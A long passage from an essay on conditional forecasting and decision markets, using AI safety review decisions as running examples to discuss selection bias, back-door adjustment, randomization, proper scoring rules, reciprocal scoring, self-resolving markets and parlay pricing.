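The harder version has a counterpart in safety. Suppose an agency has to choose between two sets of safeguards for a model and will pick the one with the lower forecast of failure. Set A has a 5% chance of failing. Set B has an 8% chance of containing a hidden defect, which would certainly make it fail. An audit will reveal any defect, but the audit and the decision are equally likely to come first. The agency will choose B unless the audit comes first and finds a defect. It will therefore choose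 B in 96% of cases, made up of the 50% in which it decides before the audit and the 46% in which the audit comes first and finds nothing. In 4% of all cases, it will choose B before the audit and B will fail. The forecast of failure given that the agency chooses B is therefore 4/96, or 4.2%, which is lower than A's 5%. If the agency has to decide before the audit, it will follow the forecasts and take B's 8% risk instead of A's 5%.

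Hanson would break the choice into steps. Just before each moment the agency might act, the agency would open markets on A, B and waiting. No audit could come between the price and the decision, so B would trade at 8% and the agency would not choose it over A. This is a good answer as long as the agency has not already seen the audit, but safety reviewers often have seen something similar.

Some of Dynomight's readers replied that the bias shrinks when an option is likely to be chosen. A trader can overpay for a long shot at little risk, because she will almost certainly get a refund. If her own bid would push the option over the line, she has to believe that it is worth the price. The arithmetic partly supports them. When acceptance does not change the facts,

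P(failure) − P(failure | acceptance) = P(rejection) × [P(failure | rejection) − P(failure | acceptance)].

In the example, the gap is 40% × 25 points, or 10 points. If the agency accepted 95% of claims and the failure rates in the two groups stayed the same, the gap would be 1.25 points. But when failures are rare, even a small gap can be large relative to the conditional forecast. Suppose the agency accepts 95% of claims and 1% of those fail, while all of the rejected 5% would have failed. If the agency accepted every claim, the failure rate would be 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or 5.95%, almost six times the conditional forecast.

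The bias is worst for claims that the agency will probably reject. If a claim has a 2% chance of acceptance, the agency would accept it only after remarkable new evidence turned up. A forecaster could therefore believe that the claim is probably false and still honestly give it a 3% chance of failing if accepted.

*futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* (2026) raises a more radical objection, arguing that the bias survives even when the market makes the decision and nobody outside it has private information. Its example is a proposal to build a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe that markets approve such monuments only in good times, approval becomes a sign of a strong economy, and the bull may be approved even though it wastes money. The safety equivalent might be a proposal to stop monitoring a model. Traders could take approval as a sign that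 other traders know the model is well behaved. They would then forecast a lower chance of failure with monitoring off than with it on, even though turning it off adds risk.

According to the essay, the effect weakens when traders already know the underlying conditions well. It should also fade towards the close of trading, if prices reflect most of what other people know by then. The evidence from practice is circumstantial. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran internal markets on whether certain car features would interest customers if the company tested them, and prices for the less promising features were too high. Traders may have reasoned that Ford would test only features with some merit. But Ford may have refunded bets on features it never showed to customers, so the prices are hard to interpret.

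### Remedies

Changing the payment formula won't help if the market refunds every bet on a rejected claim. Two forecasters might agree that 60% of claims will be accepted and that 5% of those will fail. One thinks 30% of the rejected claims would have failed, and the other thinks 60%. They expect the same payments from any such market, yet their causal probabilities of failure across all claims are 15% and 27%.

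If the laboratory also tests rejected models, as in the invented example, an unconditional market on failure gives the 15% directly, but only if acceptance has no effect on failure. With the rates in the table of release effects, this market would still give 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%, but the causal probability would be 21%.

The most direct remedy is to publish the reviewers' information before anyone forecasts. Forecasters who could see the test report would say 3% or 33%, and they would learn nothing more from the agency's decision if the agency relied only on that report. A report that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards is dangerous to publish, but the agency could publish a grade instead. In the example, "clean" or "alarming" would be enough. Hanson also suggests letting people with inside information trade, which brings their knowledge into the price but lets reviewers bet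 on a decision they control.

Forecasts made just before the decision can reflect late news. Hanson recommends announcing the time of the decision, reading the price over a short, known period, and paying more for information just before that period to encourage traders to reveal it. If everyone sees the test report on Monday and the agency decides on Tuesday, Monday night's forecast is sound, but if only the agency has the report, that forecast is still 5%.

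#### Conditioning on more variables

Forecasters who cannot see the report can still give a separate forecast for each thing it might contain. The back-door adjustment formula combines those forecasts into a causal probability:

P(failure | do(acceptance)) = Σ P(failure | acceptance, Z = z) × P(Z = z).

Z stands for whatever influences the decision and is also connected with failure, and the sum runs over its possible values. Here Z is the test report.

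| Test report | Share of accepted claims | Share of all claims | Failure rate if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.3% | 60% | 3% |
| Alarming | 6.7% | 40% | 33% |

The ordinary conditional forecast weights each group's failure rate by its share of accepted claims, which gives 93.3% × 3% + 6.7% × 33% = 5%. The adjustment uses each group's share of all claims instead, which gives 60% × 3% + 40% × 33% = 15%. The adjustment's name comes from causal diagrams, where the report opens a "back door" between acceptance and failure, and holding the report fixed closes it.

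The calculation depends heavily on the 4 claims in 100 that the agency accepts despite an alarming report. If it never accepted such claims, nobody could check the 33%, and every bet on that combination would end in a refund. The formula also fails if Z leaves out something important, such as a private conversation with the developer's engineers. Adding every available variable to Z doesn't solve this. Dynomight warns against controlling for anything the decision affects, which here would include the number of user complaints after release.

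*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) applies the formula to betting on an American presidential election. The result of the election has no effect on the risk of a nuclear attack, but both depend on whether a dictator stays in power. The chance of an attack is 2/7 whoever wins, yet the conditional market shows 1/3 for one candidate and 1/4 for the other. The bias can arise even when all the traders know these probabilities and nobody has secret information, as long as the dictator's fate becomes clear before the election. Adjusting for his fate gives the correct 2/7, but Anders_H doubts that the method is practical, because the number of markets grows exponentially with the number of variables, almost all of them end in refunds, and traders may disagree about which variables to include.

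AI forecasters remove part of that difficulty by making forecasts cheaper, though this does not help with a variable that nobody thought to include. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but only moderately expensive with AI. At least one company is already trying something similar, though he knows of no studies of how well it works.

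#### Randomizing the decision

Randomizing the decision needs no list of variables. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On a roll of 1 to 19, the agency decides as it likes and the market refunds all bets. On a 20, a coin flip decides and the bets stand. Since the coin flip has no connection with the test report, a forecast conditional on a 20 followed by acceptance is the causal probability. This method needs special payment rules. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes giving each scientific study a flat 5% chance of a replication attempt and scaling up the payoffs to match. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the best-priced option can fail to reward honesty.

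The bets have to be conditional on the die. If the agency let a coin decide 5% of cases but left the market conditional on acceptance in general, the forecast in the example would rise only from 5% to 5.4%. The bronze bull essay makes the same criticism of randomizing only a small share of decisions.

Out of 1,000 claims, the die would make the agency accept about 10 that it would otherwise have rejected. About 3 of those would fail, or 4 or 5 if release itself causes failures. Accepting claims at random is hard to defend when a model might help somebody build a weapon, and Dynomight similarly hopes that NATO won't randomize its no-fly zones.

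Hanson proposes a less demanding scheme, in which the decision-maker randomly rejects about 5% of the proposals it would have accepted. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change. A reader asked whether the market would have to be conditional on the random rejection. In the safety example it clearly would, because adding 3 randomly rejected claims to the 40 ordinary rejections would lower the failure rate given rejection only from 30% to about 28%. If release causes failures, a market conditional on random rejection would trade at 2%, against 5% for accepted claims, and the agency would learn that release adds 3 percentage points of risk to the claims it accepts. It would still not learn that 45% of the others would fail if it accepted them.

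Close votes can sometimes substitute for random assignment. Hanson has suggested election markets in which bets stand only if the result is very close, since chance then largely decides the winner. An agency whose panel often splits 3–2 could compare claims that narrowly passed with claims that narrowly failed. The result would apply to borderline claims, which an agency needs to know about before it changes its standard. But a split vote may itself affect outcomes, for example if a developer that barely won approval becomes more careful.

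### Replaying the decision

Alexander describes a plan by the Forecasting Research Institute to measure causal forecasting in Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations expand, trade and fight. Nobody can replay a real year to see what would have happened if a model had been rejected instead of released, but researchers can load a saved game, change exactly one thing and play on. They can repeat this many times to see the range of outcomes. Forecasting the real world is harder, but Alexander sees no obvious reason why ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts should differ much more in difficulty there than in Freeciv.

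The institute has already built a first version. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) give forecasters a report on a game at turn 60 and ask about later turns. They distinguish the probability of an outcome, its probability in games where some event happened naturally, and its probability when researchers impose the event by editing the saved game. In the safety example with release effects, these would be 15%, 5% and 21%.

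Lee and colleagues tried two edits, changing a civilization's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. They collected forecasts from nine AI models, with and without telling them about the edit. On average, every model's forecasts were closer to the outcome in the edited game when it was told about the edit, though the gains were small. In a separate check on Claude Opus 4.5, a meaningless condition left the Brier score almost unchanged (0.165, against 0.169 with no condition), but the change to a republic worsened it to 0.360. The model was evidently reacting to the content of the condition, but that large deterioration is hard to reconcile with the average gains. Lee and colleagues present these runs as demonstrations. Their released questions do not yet cover games in which the event happened naturally, so they cannot be used to test whether a forecaster distinguishes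 the conditional probability from the causal one.

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a separate Freeciv project, compares each edited game with an unedited copy and with a placebo, meaning an edit that should hardly matter. Most of the eleven AI models tested predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but they were much worse at predicting size. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for always predicting no effect, the best model scored −0.08 in the main setting. The models changed their forecasts about as much for placebos as for real edits. A sponsor who asks an AI forecaster what acceptance would change could use the same control by also asking about something irrelevant, such as a new reference number on the approval form, and checking how much the forecast changes.

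## Scoring a forecaster when the condition may not occur

An insurer that covers only accepted claims wants the conditional forecast, which is 5% in the invented example. It can keep the forecast secret so that it doesn't influence the agency. But if the agency rejects the claim, there is no outcome to compare the forecast with. The obvious payment rule is to pay the forecaster according to her score if the agency accepts the claim, and a fixed amount, possibly zero, if it doesn't.

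### Why a proper rule stays proper

Let a be the probability of acceptance and q the forecaster's probability of failure given acceptance. She reports p. If the agency accepts, she receives the score S(p, y), written as a reward, where y is 1 if the claim fails and 0 if it holds. If the agency rejects, she receives a fixed amount c. Her expected payment is

a × [q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0)] + (1 − a) × c.

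The bracketed term is her expected score when acceptance is certain. Her report appears only in that term, and multiplying the term by a positive number doesn't change which report maximizes it. If the scoring rule is proper, that report is q, so the rule stays proper when the condition may not occur.

The proof holds only if a is the same whatever she reports. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, start from a more general formula in which the report can change the probability of each action, and that case requires different payments. They also distinguish a proper rule, under which no report earns more than the honest one, from a strictly proper rule, under which every other report earns less. If the forecaster is certain that the agency will reject, a is zero and every report earns c, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

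She should report 5% rather than the 15% that applies to all claims, because the rule scores her only in the "agency accepts" row of the example.

Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, applies the same reasoning to any outcome that a sponsor will check only with some probability, such as the results of ten scientific studies of which perhaps one will get a replication. The chance of a check must not depend on the answer, though. Suppose the laboratory tests an accepted model only after users complain, and that complaints lead to a test for 80% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones. A forecaster who earns a score only on tested claims does best to report

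(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 17%.

That is the honest probability of failure given acceptance and a test, but the insurer wanted 5%. Random audits avoid the problem.

### Called-off bets

In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti explained conditional probability in terms of bets that both sides call off if the condition does not occur, as happens with trades in a conditional market. On his account, a forecaster's probability that a claim will fail, given acceptance, is the price at which she would either buy or sell such a bet that pays one dollar if the claim fails.

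De Finetti's argument also shows that this price must be consistent with her other probabilities. Suppose she values an "accepted and fails" ticket at 3 cents and a "rejected" ticket at 40 cents, but would pay 10 cents for the called-off bet. An opponent sells her the bet for 10 cents. He then buys one "accepted and fails" ticket from her for 3 cents and a tenth of a "rejected" ticket for 4 cents. If the agency accepts and the claim fails, his ticket covers the dollar he owes her. If the agency rejects, his tenth of a ticket covers the 10-cent refund. If it accepts and the claim holds, he owes nothing. He keeps 3 cents in every case. With her other two prices fixed, she can prevent this only by pricing the bet at 5 cents.

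Scoring her only on acceptance amounts to offering her called-off bets at every price at once. Under the Brier score, reporting p instead of zero changes her reward by

y² − (p − y)² = 2py − p² = ∫₀ᵖ 2(y − x) dx.

The integral is the profit from buying, at every price x from zero to p, a small quantity of a contract that pays y. The forecaster wants to buy at every price below her own probability, q, and at none above it, so she sets p equal to q. If the agency rejects, the insurer cancels all the purchases.

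Under the logarithmic score she buys at the same prices, but the quantity at price x is 1/(x(1 − x)) instead of the Brier score's 2, which comes to 21 at 5 cents and 101 at 1 cent. MacKay (2025) uses these quantities in *Who has the best probabilities?* to compare how the rules treat small errors. The Brier score penalizes an error of a given size equally at every probability, while the logarithmic score penalizes it most heavily near 0 and 1, where most safety forecasts lie.

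### How little honesty is worth

When a forecaster believes 5% but reports 1%, the false report adds 0.0016 to her expected Brier loss if acceptance is certain, and 0.00096 if acceptance has a 60% chance. If the insurer pays 1,000 dollars per unit of Brier score, the false report costs her an expected 96 cents in the second case.

Few people will lie about a safety claim when they gain nothing by it. The bigger worry is that they won't do the work. Suppose a forecaster could spend a day reading test reports to learn whether the chance of failure is 1% or 9%, which she considers equally likely. The reading would improve her expected Brier score by 0.00096. At 1,000 dollars per unit of score, she would expect to earn an extra 96 cents under the Brier score, or about 12 dollars under the logarithmic score.

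The insurer can make up for possible rejections by raising the stakes. Dividing the payments by 0.6, the chance of acceptance, gives the forecaster the same incentive she would have if acceptance were certain. A claim with a 2% chance of acceptance would need stakes 50 times as high as under certain acceptance. The insurer should choose this multiplier itself, because if it relied on the forecaster's estimate of the chance of acceptance, she could change her stakes by misreporting that estimate.

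The two scores come in different units, so their raw numbers are not comparable. The Brier score is in squared probabilities, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* considers hard to read. The logarithmic score is in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A fairer comparison is to ask how much money each rule must put at risk to give the same incentive:

| | Brier | Logarithmic |
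|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from reporting 1% instead of 5%, acceptance certain | 0.0016 | 0.041 nats |
| The same, with a 60% chance of acceptance | 0.00096 | 0.025 nats |
| Dollars per unit that make this loss worth $100 | 104,000 | 4,000 |
| Penalty for an honest 5% forecast if the accepted claim fails | $94,000 | $12,000 |

For this mistake, the logarithmic score provides the same incentive with about an eighth of the penalty. Either score exposes an honest forecaster to a large loss in order to give her a 100-dollar reason to be careful. The proof also assumes that she cares only about her expected earnings. A forecaster who dislikes risk may report a probability different from the one she believes, to reduce her largest possible loss.

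The gap widens at still lower probabilities. A forecaster who believes 0.1% and reports 0.01%, again at 1,000 dollars per unit and a 60% chance of acceptance, expects to lose a twentieth of a cent under the Brier score and 84 cents under the logarithmic score. If she reports zero, her expected loss is still less than a tenth of a cent under the Brier score but infinite under the logarithmic score. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) allows infinite scores in its theory of truthful payments essentially just to accommodate the logarithmic rule.

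*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) prefers the logarithmic score for rare events such as droughts in Britain, and defends its harsh penalty for forecasts of zero. It supports this with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of failure after n successes in a row at 1/(n + 2). After twenty accepted claims without a failure, the estimate would be 1/22, or about 4.5%, well above zero.

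MacKay describes a third proper rule, intended for events like earthquakes. It pays the forecaster 1 − p whatever happens, and adds ln p, a negative number, if the event occurs. If she believes the probability is 5% but reports 1%, her expected score falls by 0.040, almost the same as under the logarithmic score. This rule is easier to explain to an expert, because a forecast of 5% costs her 5% of her fee and leaves her owing less after a failure than a lower forecast would. It also needs a ban on forecasts of zero.

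### What a short record proves

When failures are rare, an insurer needs many claims to find out which forecasters are good. The chance of seeing 20 accepted claims without a failure is 36% if the failure rate is 5%, and 82% if it is 1%. An insurer that initially thought the two rates equally likely should put only 70% on the lower one after such a record. Rejecting a 5% failure rate at the usual 95% confidence level would take 59 accepted claims without a failure, and rejecting a 1% rate would take 299.

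MacKay calculates that, on questions with even odds, a forecaster who is always ten points off has a 16% chance over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400, of beating someone who knows the true probabilities by luck. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, similarly writes in the blog post *the forecasting proficiency test* that separating skill from luck takes on the order of 100 questions.

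For safety claims, suppose one forecaster always says 5% and another always says 1%, and the agency accepts 120 claims that fail independently. The forecaster who is wrong about the rate can still end up with the better score:

| True failure rate | Wrong forecaster wins on Brier | Wrong forecaster wins on logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 6% |
| 1% | 3% | 12% |

The logarithmic score does not solve the problem of having too few failures. It ranks the 5% forecaster higher once more than about 2.5% of claims have failed, compared with 3% for the Brier score, so it wrongly rejects that forecaster less often but wrongly favors them more often. To get 120 accepted claims at a 60% acceptance rate, the agency would have to review 200. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) sensibly recommends checking, before any results come in, whether the expected amount of data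 could separate two forecasts. Its example, for events with a probability of 0.001, uses between 2,000 and 20,000 cases.

Pooling claims from several developers produces outcomes faster, but it works only if the forecasters answer the same questions. A forecaster who knows the exact risks expects a Brier penalty of 0.0475 on claims with a 5% failure rate and 0.16 on claims with a 20% rate. Ranking two people who covered different claims would therefore mostly reward whoever got the safer ones. MacKay concludes that scores cannot be compared fairly across sets of events with different frequencies.

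Pooled claims may also fail together. If 20 claims depend on the same safeguard, so that they all hold or all fail, a clean record has a probability of 95%, not the 36% it would have if the claims were independent, and the insurer has seen only one outcome. If the claims are only partly correlated, with each developer contributing five whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, 120 claims carry about as much information as 40 independent ones.

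A pooled record can still show whether a forecaster tells safe claims from risky ones. The Brier score splits into parts for this purpose:

Brier penalty = uncertainty − resolution + reliability error.

Uncertainty depends only on how often claims fail. Resolution measures how much the failure rate differs between the groups into which the forecaster sorts the claims, and reliability error measures how far her forecasts are from the actual rate in each group. Suppose 5 of 100 accepted claims fail. A forecaster who says 5% every time has no reliability error and no resolution, and scores 0.0475. A second forecaster says 1% for 80 claims, of which one fails, and 20% for the other 20, of which four fail. Her resolution is 0.0056, her reliability error is negligible, and she scores 0.0419. An insurer setting a separate premium for each model should prefer the second forecaster, although five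 failures are too few to be very confident that her sorting reflects skill.

A prize for the best record would make these problems worse. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that each of 20 accepted claims has a 5% chance of failing, and the best Brier score wins a prize. If all ten are honest, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of the prize. If one of them forecasts 0% for every claim instead, she wins outright whenever no claim fails, which happens 36% of the time. A bonus for passing a threshold has the same defect, and MacKay advises making rewards proportional to the score. He won his department's 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002, after switching to more cautious forecasts near the end to protect his lead. He thinks he was probably lucky, because by his rule of thumb a convincing win needs a margin of about 0.02.

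### When nobody will see the outcome

The agency may reject a claim and never test the model, or the question may be causal, and no single decision can answer it. For catastrophes, Lehmann points out that experts will not be motivated by the prospect of being paid afterward. An expert who counts only what she would be paid if the catastrophe doesn't happen does best by reporting a probability of zero.

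#### Scoring one panel against another

A sponsor can instead score a forecast against other people's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide forecasters with strong records into two independent teams. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets. Because this scoring doesn't require an outcome, the question can be causal, such as how likely failure would be if the agency had to accept the claim tomorrow with everything else unchanged. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest the method for long-range scenarios too.

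Honest forecasts can be an equilibrium here, meaning that nobody gains by changing her own forecast while the others keep theirs, but there may be other equilibria. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they all give the same figure for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They might all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling, and in each case none of them would gain by switching alone. The first two answers stop being equilibria if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the serious modeling, and if all of them expect it to lead to the same figure.

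In the paper's formal model, each forecaster gets an independent, unbiased estimate of the truth, and the harder she works, the more precise it is. She expects the other estimates to center on the truth too, so her own estimate is her best guess at their average. Under these assumptions, a larger prize leads forecasters to work harder.

These assumptions fail when the teams share an error. Suppose both teams rely on the developer's test report and will say 1%, but one forecaster has noticed a flaw in the tests and believes 5%. If she reports 5%, she loses 0.0016 under a squared-distance rule. She would lose the same amount under ordinary Brier scoring by reporting 1% when acceptance is certain. Reciprocal scoring therefore gives her an incentive to keep quiet about the flaw, and the sponsor sees two independent teams in close agreement.

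Karger and colleagues reply that large teams rarely miss useful information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. But a flaw in one model's safeguards may be much harder to find. If each person had only a 1% chance of finding it, the team would miss it about 60% of the time. If one person did find it, the median forecast would hardly move unless she convinced her teammates.

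The evidence for reciprocal scoring is encouraging but limited. In the study, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as Covid cases and oil prices, nearly four weeks ahead. Some expected Brier scoring, some expected reciprocal scoring against a panel of superforecasters, and a control group expected no scoring. On the main measure, people who expected reciprocal scoring did about as well as those who expected Brier scoring, and better than the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, they did slightly worse than the Brier group (p = 0.03).

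Lehmann notes that participants in this experiment predicted the forecasts of superforecasters, whom they could reasonably expect to be close to the truth. The experiment therefore did not test two similar teams predicting each other. Both scored groups also competed for prizes for the top five, which distorts the incentives, and the questions were not about rare events. For rare events, Lehmann cites a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues, in which scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did.

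Other experiments have gone badly. Gao and colleagues had people play a repeated game that rewarded them for how their reports compared with other players' reports. The players soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, and people paid a flat fee were more truthful. The game made collusion unusually easy. But Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms of this general type and does not yet recommend any of them for policy or business.

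#### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a market's last forecast in place of the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few people, k of them, receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns

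r × ln(new/old) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − new)/(1 − old)),

where "old" is the forecast she found, "new" is the one she left, and r is the final forecast. This is the market scoring rule from the earlier example with Ana and Ben, averaged as though the claim had a probability r of failing. If their market closes much later at 18%, Ana earns 2.82 dollars for her move from 10% to 20%, and Ben loses 21 cents on his move back to 15%.

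Because the market ends at random, no forecaster can know that hers is the forecast that will settle it. The flat fee addresses another incentive to misreport. Someone close to the end could earn more by exaggerating to pull the final forecast toward her own, because two confident forecasts that agree pay better than two uncertain ones. With k later forecasters between her and the end, their information mostly outweighs hers. The fee itself does no harm, for the same reason that a fixed payment on rejection does none.

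Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under five assumptions:

- Everyone is rational, indifferent to risk, and knows that the others are too.
- Everyone starts from the same prior probabilities.
- Different pieces of private information lead to different forecasts, so that later forecasters can work out what earlier ones knew.
- Once the true answer is given, one person's information says nothing about another's.
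- Everyone's information is worth at least a certain minimum, and nobody's is close to conclusive.

There is also an equilibrium in which everyone repeats the same number, but it pays nothing, because nobody improves on the forecast she found.

The number of forecasters required could be a serious obstacle. Suppose each forecaster has one private warning sign, which appears 80% of the time if the claim is false and 20% of the time if it is true. By the paper's formula, 21 later forecasters are enough to guarantee that nobody can expect to shift the final forecast by more than one percentage point by lying. If the sign is weaker, appearing 60% and 40% of the time, the guarantee requires 149. Fewer might be enough in practice, since the formula gives only an upper limit on the shift. But it would be hard to find even 21 people with independent evidence about one model's safeguards. Most of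 them will have read the same test report, and if that report is wrong, scoring against the final forecast will favor those who believed it.

In *Carroll Mechanisms*, Brown and McCormick (2026) doubt the assumption that traders share priors. They imagine two groups of traders with different views of how the world works. If the last trader ignores the other group, she settles everyone's payments by her own group's views, and members of the other group no longer gain by being honest. This problem is likely with AI risk, since the worried experts and the superforecasters in McCaslin and colleagues' study disagreed widely about the chance of extinction. Brown and McCormick also note that a market with anonymous accounts can count only the last k trades, several of which could come from one person.

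One remedy in the original paper is to make the last k forecasters people the sponsor trusts. For a safety claim, these forecasters could be evaluators who each run their own tests. Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments on whether the mechanism works in practice.

If the truth can be found at all, it is better to base a forecaster's payment on it, even when the chance of finding it is small, than on other people's opinions, which are always available. If the insurer audits a random fifth of accepted claims and the agency accepts 60%, the forecaster has a 12% chance of receiving a score. By the same proof, she should still report 5%, and the insurer can restore the incentive by multiplying the payments by about eight. The insurer should not add a reward for agreeing with a panel. If squared distances from the truth and from the panel's forecast are penalized equally, a forecaster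 who believes 5% and expects the panel to say 1% would do best to report 3%.

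## Calculating the conditional from joint and component forecasts

When the agency rejects a claim, a forecaster whose pay depends on P(failure | acceptance) gets no score. A sponsor who wants to score every claim can ask for a joint forecast, which here is the probability that the agency accepts the claim and the claim then fails. A rejection answers that question at once, and nobody has to test the rejected model. The sponsor also asks for the probability of acceptance, and divides:

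P(failure | acceptance) = P(failure and acceptance) / P(acceptance) = 3% / 60% = 5%.

Asking for all four cells of the original table gives the same answer, plus the 30% failure rate of rejected claims. But the sponsor can settle the two "rejected" cells only if the laboratory also tests rejected models. Without those tests, the sponsor can ask about three outcomes: "accepted and fails", "accepted and holds" and "rejected".

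A proper scoring rule rewards the forecaster for honestly reporting both the joint probability and the probability of the condition. Dividing the first by the second gives her conditional forecast. Because the sponsor doesn't pay her for the ratio, she gains nothing by misreporting either number to change it. This holds as long as her forecasts don't affect which action is chosen; markets that use joint outcomes to choose an action need different payments.

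Under the logarithmic score, scoring every claim gives the forecaster no more incentive to report the conditional forecast accurately than scoring that forecast directly. Suppose the sponsor scores her forecast of the three outcomes. If the agency accepts the claim and it fails, her reward is ln 0.03, the sum of her score for predicting acceptance (ln 0.60) and her score for predicting failure given acceptance (ln 0.05). If the agency rejects the claim, her reward is ln 0.40, which depends only on her acceptance forecast, so rejections provide no evidence about whether the 5% is accurate. If she reports 1% when she believes 5%, she expects to lose 0.025 nats under either method.

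The Brier score gives a forecaster even less reason to be careful. If she treats the 5% as 1%, she reports a joint probability of 0.6% instead of 3%. At 1,000 dollars per unit of score, she expects to lose 58 cents, compared with 96 cents under direct scoring. If the chance of acceptance is only 6%, the expected losses are 0.6 cents and 10 cents respectively. The main advantages of the joint question are that ordinary forecasting sites can handle it without refunds and that the sponsor can compare the result with a direct answer.

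A sponsor with a panel should average the joint forecasts and the acceptance forecasts before dividing. Suppose one forecaster gives 3% for the joint and 60% for acceptance, which implies a conditional of 5%, and another gives 4% and 20%, which implies 20%. Dividing the averages gives 3.5% / 40%, or 8.75%, while averaging the two implied conditionals gives 12.5%. If the sponsor trusts both forecasters equally beforehand, 8.75% is the better answer, because an acceptance would be evidence in favor of the forecaster who thought it more likely.

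### Small errors in large ratios

Division magnifies errors when acceptance is unlikely:

| | Joint forecast | Acceptance | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct figures | 3% | 60% | 5% |
| Joint figure one point too low | 2% | 60% | 3.3% |
| Joint figure one point too high | 4% | 60% | 6.7% |
| Acceptance one point too low | 3% | 59% | 5.1% |
| Correct figures, unlikely acceptance | 0.3% | 6% | 5% |
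| Joint figure rounded down | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Joint figure rounded up | 1% | 6% | 17% |

For small errors,

error in the conditional ≈ (error in the joint − q × error in acceptance) / P(acceptance),

where q is the conditional probability. With q at 5%, a one-point error in the joint forecast does 20 times as much damage as a one-point error in the acceptance forecast. The sponsor should therefore spend most of its effort on the joint forecast.

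Asking for more decimal places helps. If the forecaster rounds 0.3% to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, the conditional will be between about 4.2% and 5.8%. Some people may find it easier to say how many of 10,000 similar claims would be accepted and then fail. But the scoring rule may not reward the extra care. Rounding 0.3% to zero costs the forecaster an expected 0.9 cents under a Brier score that pays $1,000 per unit. When acceptance is unlikely, it is probably better to ask for the conditional directly, since rounding 5% to a whole number can't move it by more than half a percentage point.

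### Ratios of market prices

A sponsor can also divide one market price by another, but this adds new errors. If a trade costs one cent in fees, nobody profits by correcting a 3-cent contract that has drifted to 2 or 4 cents. Dividing that contract's price by a 60-cent price can then give anything from 3.3% to 6.7%.

The joint and acceptance prices also have to come from the same time, and the two contracts need the same deadline. Suppose news raises the chance of acceptance from 60% to 80%, but nobody has traded the joint contract since. Dividing the old joint price of 3 cents by the new acceptance price of 80 cents gives 3.8%, even if the true conditional is still 5%. If the acceptance contract instead runs to October and trades at 40 cents, while the joint contract counts any acceptance up to December, dividing 3 cents by 40 cents gives 7.5%.

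A less obvious problem is that the joint contract ties up money until the trial is over. Suppose every trader is certain that the claim will hold. Betting against failure at 3 cents means locking up 97 cents for a year to earn 3, a return of about 3.1%. If a savings account pays 5% and the exchange pays no interest, nobody will make that bet. The price can therefore stay as high as 4.8 cents, which implies an 8% chance that an accepted claim will fail, even though every trader is certain it will hold.

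#### Combination contracts

Polymarket and Kalshi now both sell parlays, which pay only if several outcomes all happen. A natural parlay here would combine "the agency accepts" with "the claim fails". Tupikova (2026), in *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers*, reports that Polymarket's American exchange opened parlays to the public on August 21. Ramsey and Gouker (2026), in *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season*, report that parlays made up 61% of Kalshi's nearly $5 billion of trading over one football weekend.

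Neither exchange keeps a standing price for every combination. According to Kalshi's *Combos*, a customer asks for a quote, and the order goes unfilled if nobody offers one. Eligible events usually appear shortly before they start, and complex or thinly traded combinations may attract no quotes. Each quote on Kalshi is private between the customer and the trader who made it. Users who keep asking for quotes without accepting any will reach the exchange's limits sooner. Polymarket's *How Combos Work* describes an auction in which professional traders have 400 milliseconds to submit a price and the customer has ten seconds to accept it. Polymarket allows only outcomes from approved markets.

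Rounding would not be a serious problem, because Kalshi allows combination quotes below 1 cent in steps of a hundredth of a cent, which is fine enough for a joint probability of 0.3%. Kalshi's contract terms allow combinations on elections, referendums and Federal Reserve meetings as well as sports.

The harder problem is correlation. If a trader priced the safety combination by multiplying the separate prices, she would quote 60% × 15%, or 9 cents, instead of the correct 3. Dividing by 60 cents would then give 15%, the overall failure rate, so the conditional forecast would show no effect from the review. Tupikova notes that correlated outcomes are far harder to price. When Kalshi began charging professional traders fees on parlays, it exempted only uncorrelated football ones. In *ParlayMarket*, Rana and Nadkarni (2026) criticize current platforms for either forbidding joint trades or ignoring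 correlation when handling them. They propose an automated market maker that derives single and joint prices from one shared set of probabilities, and report that it worked on simulated markets and past Kalshi data.

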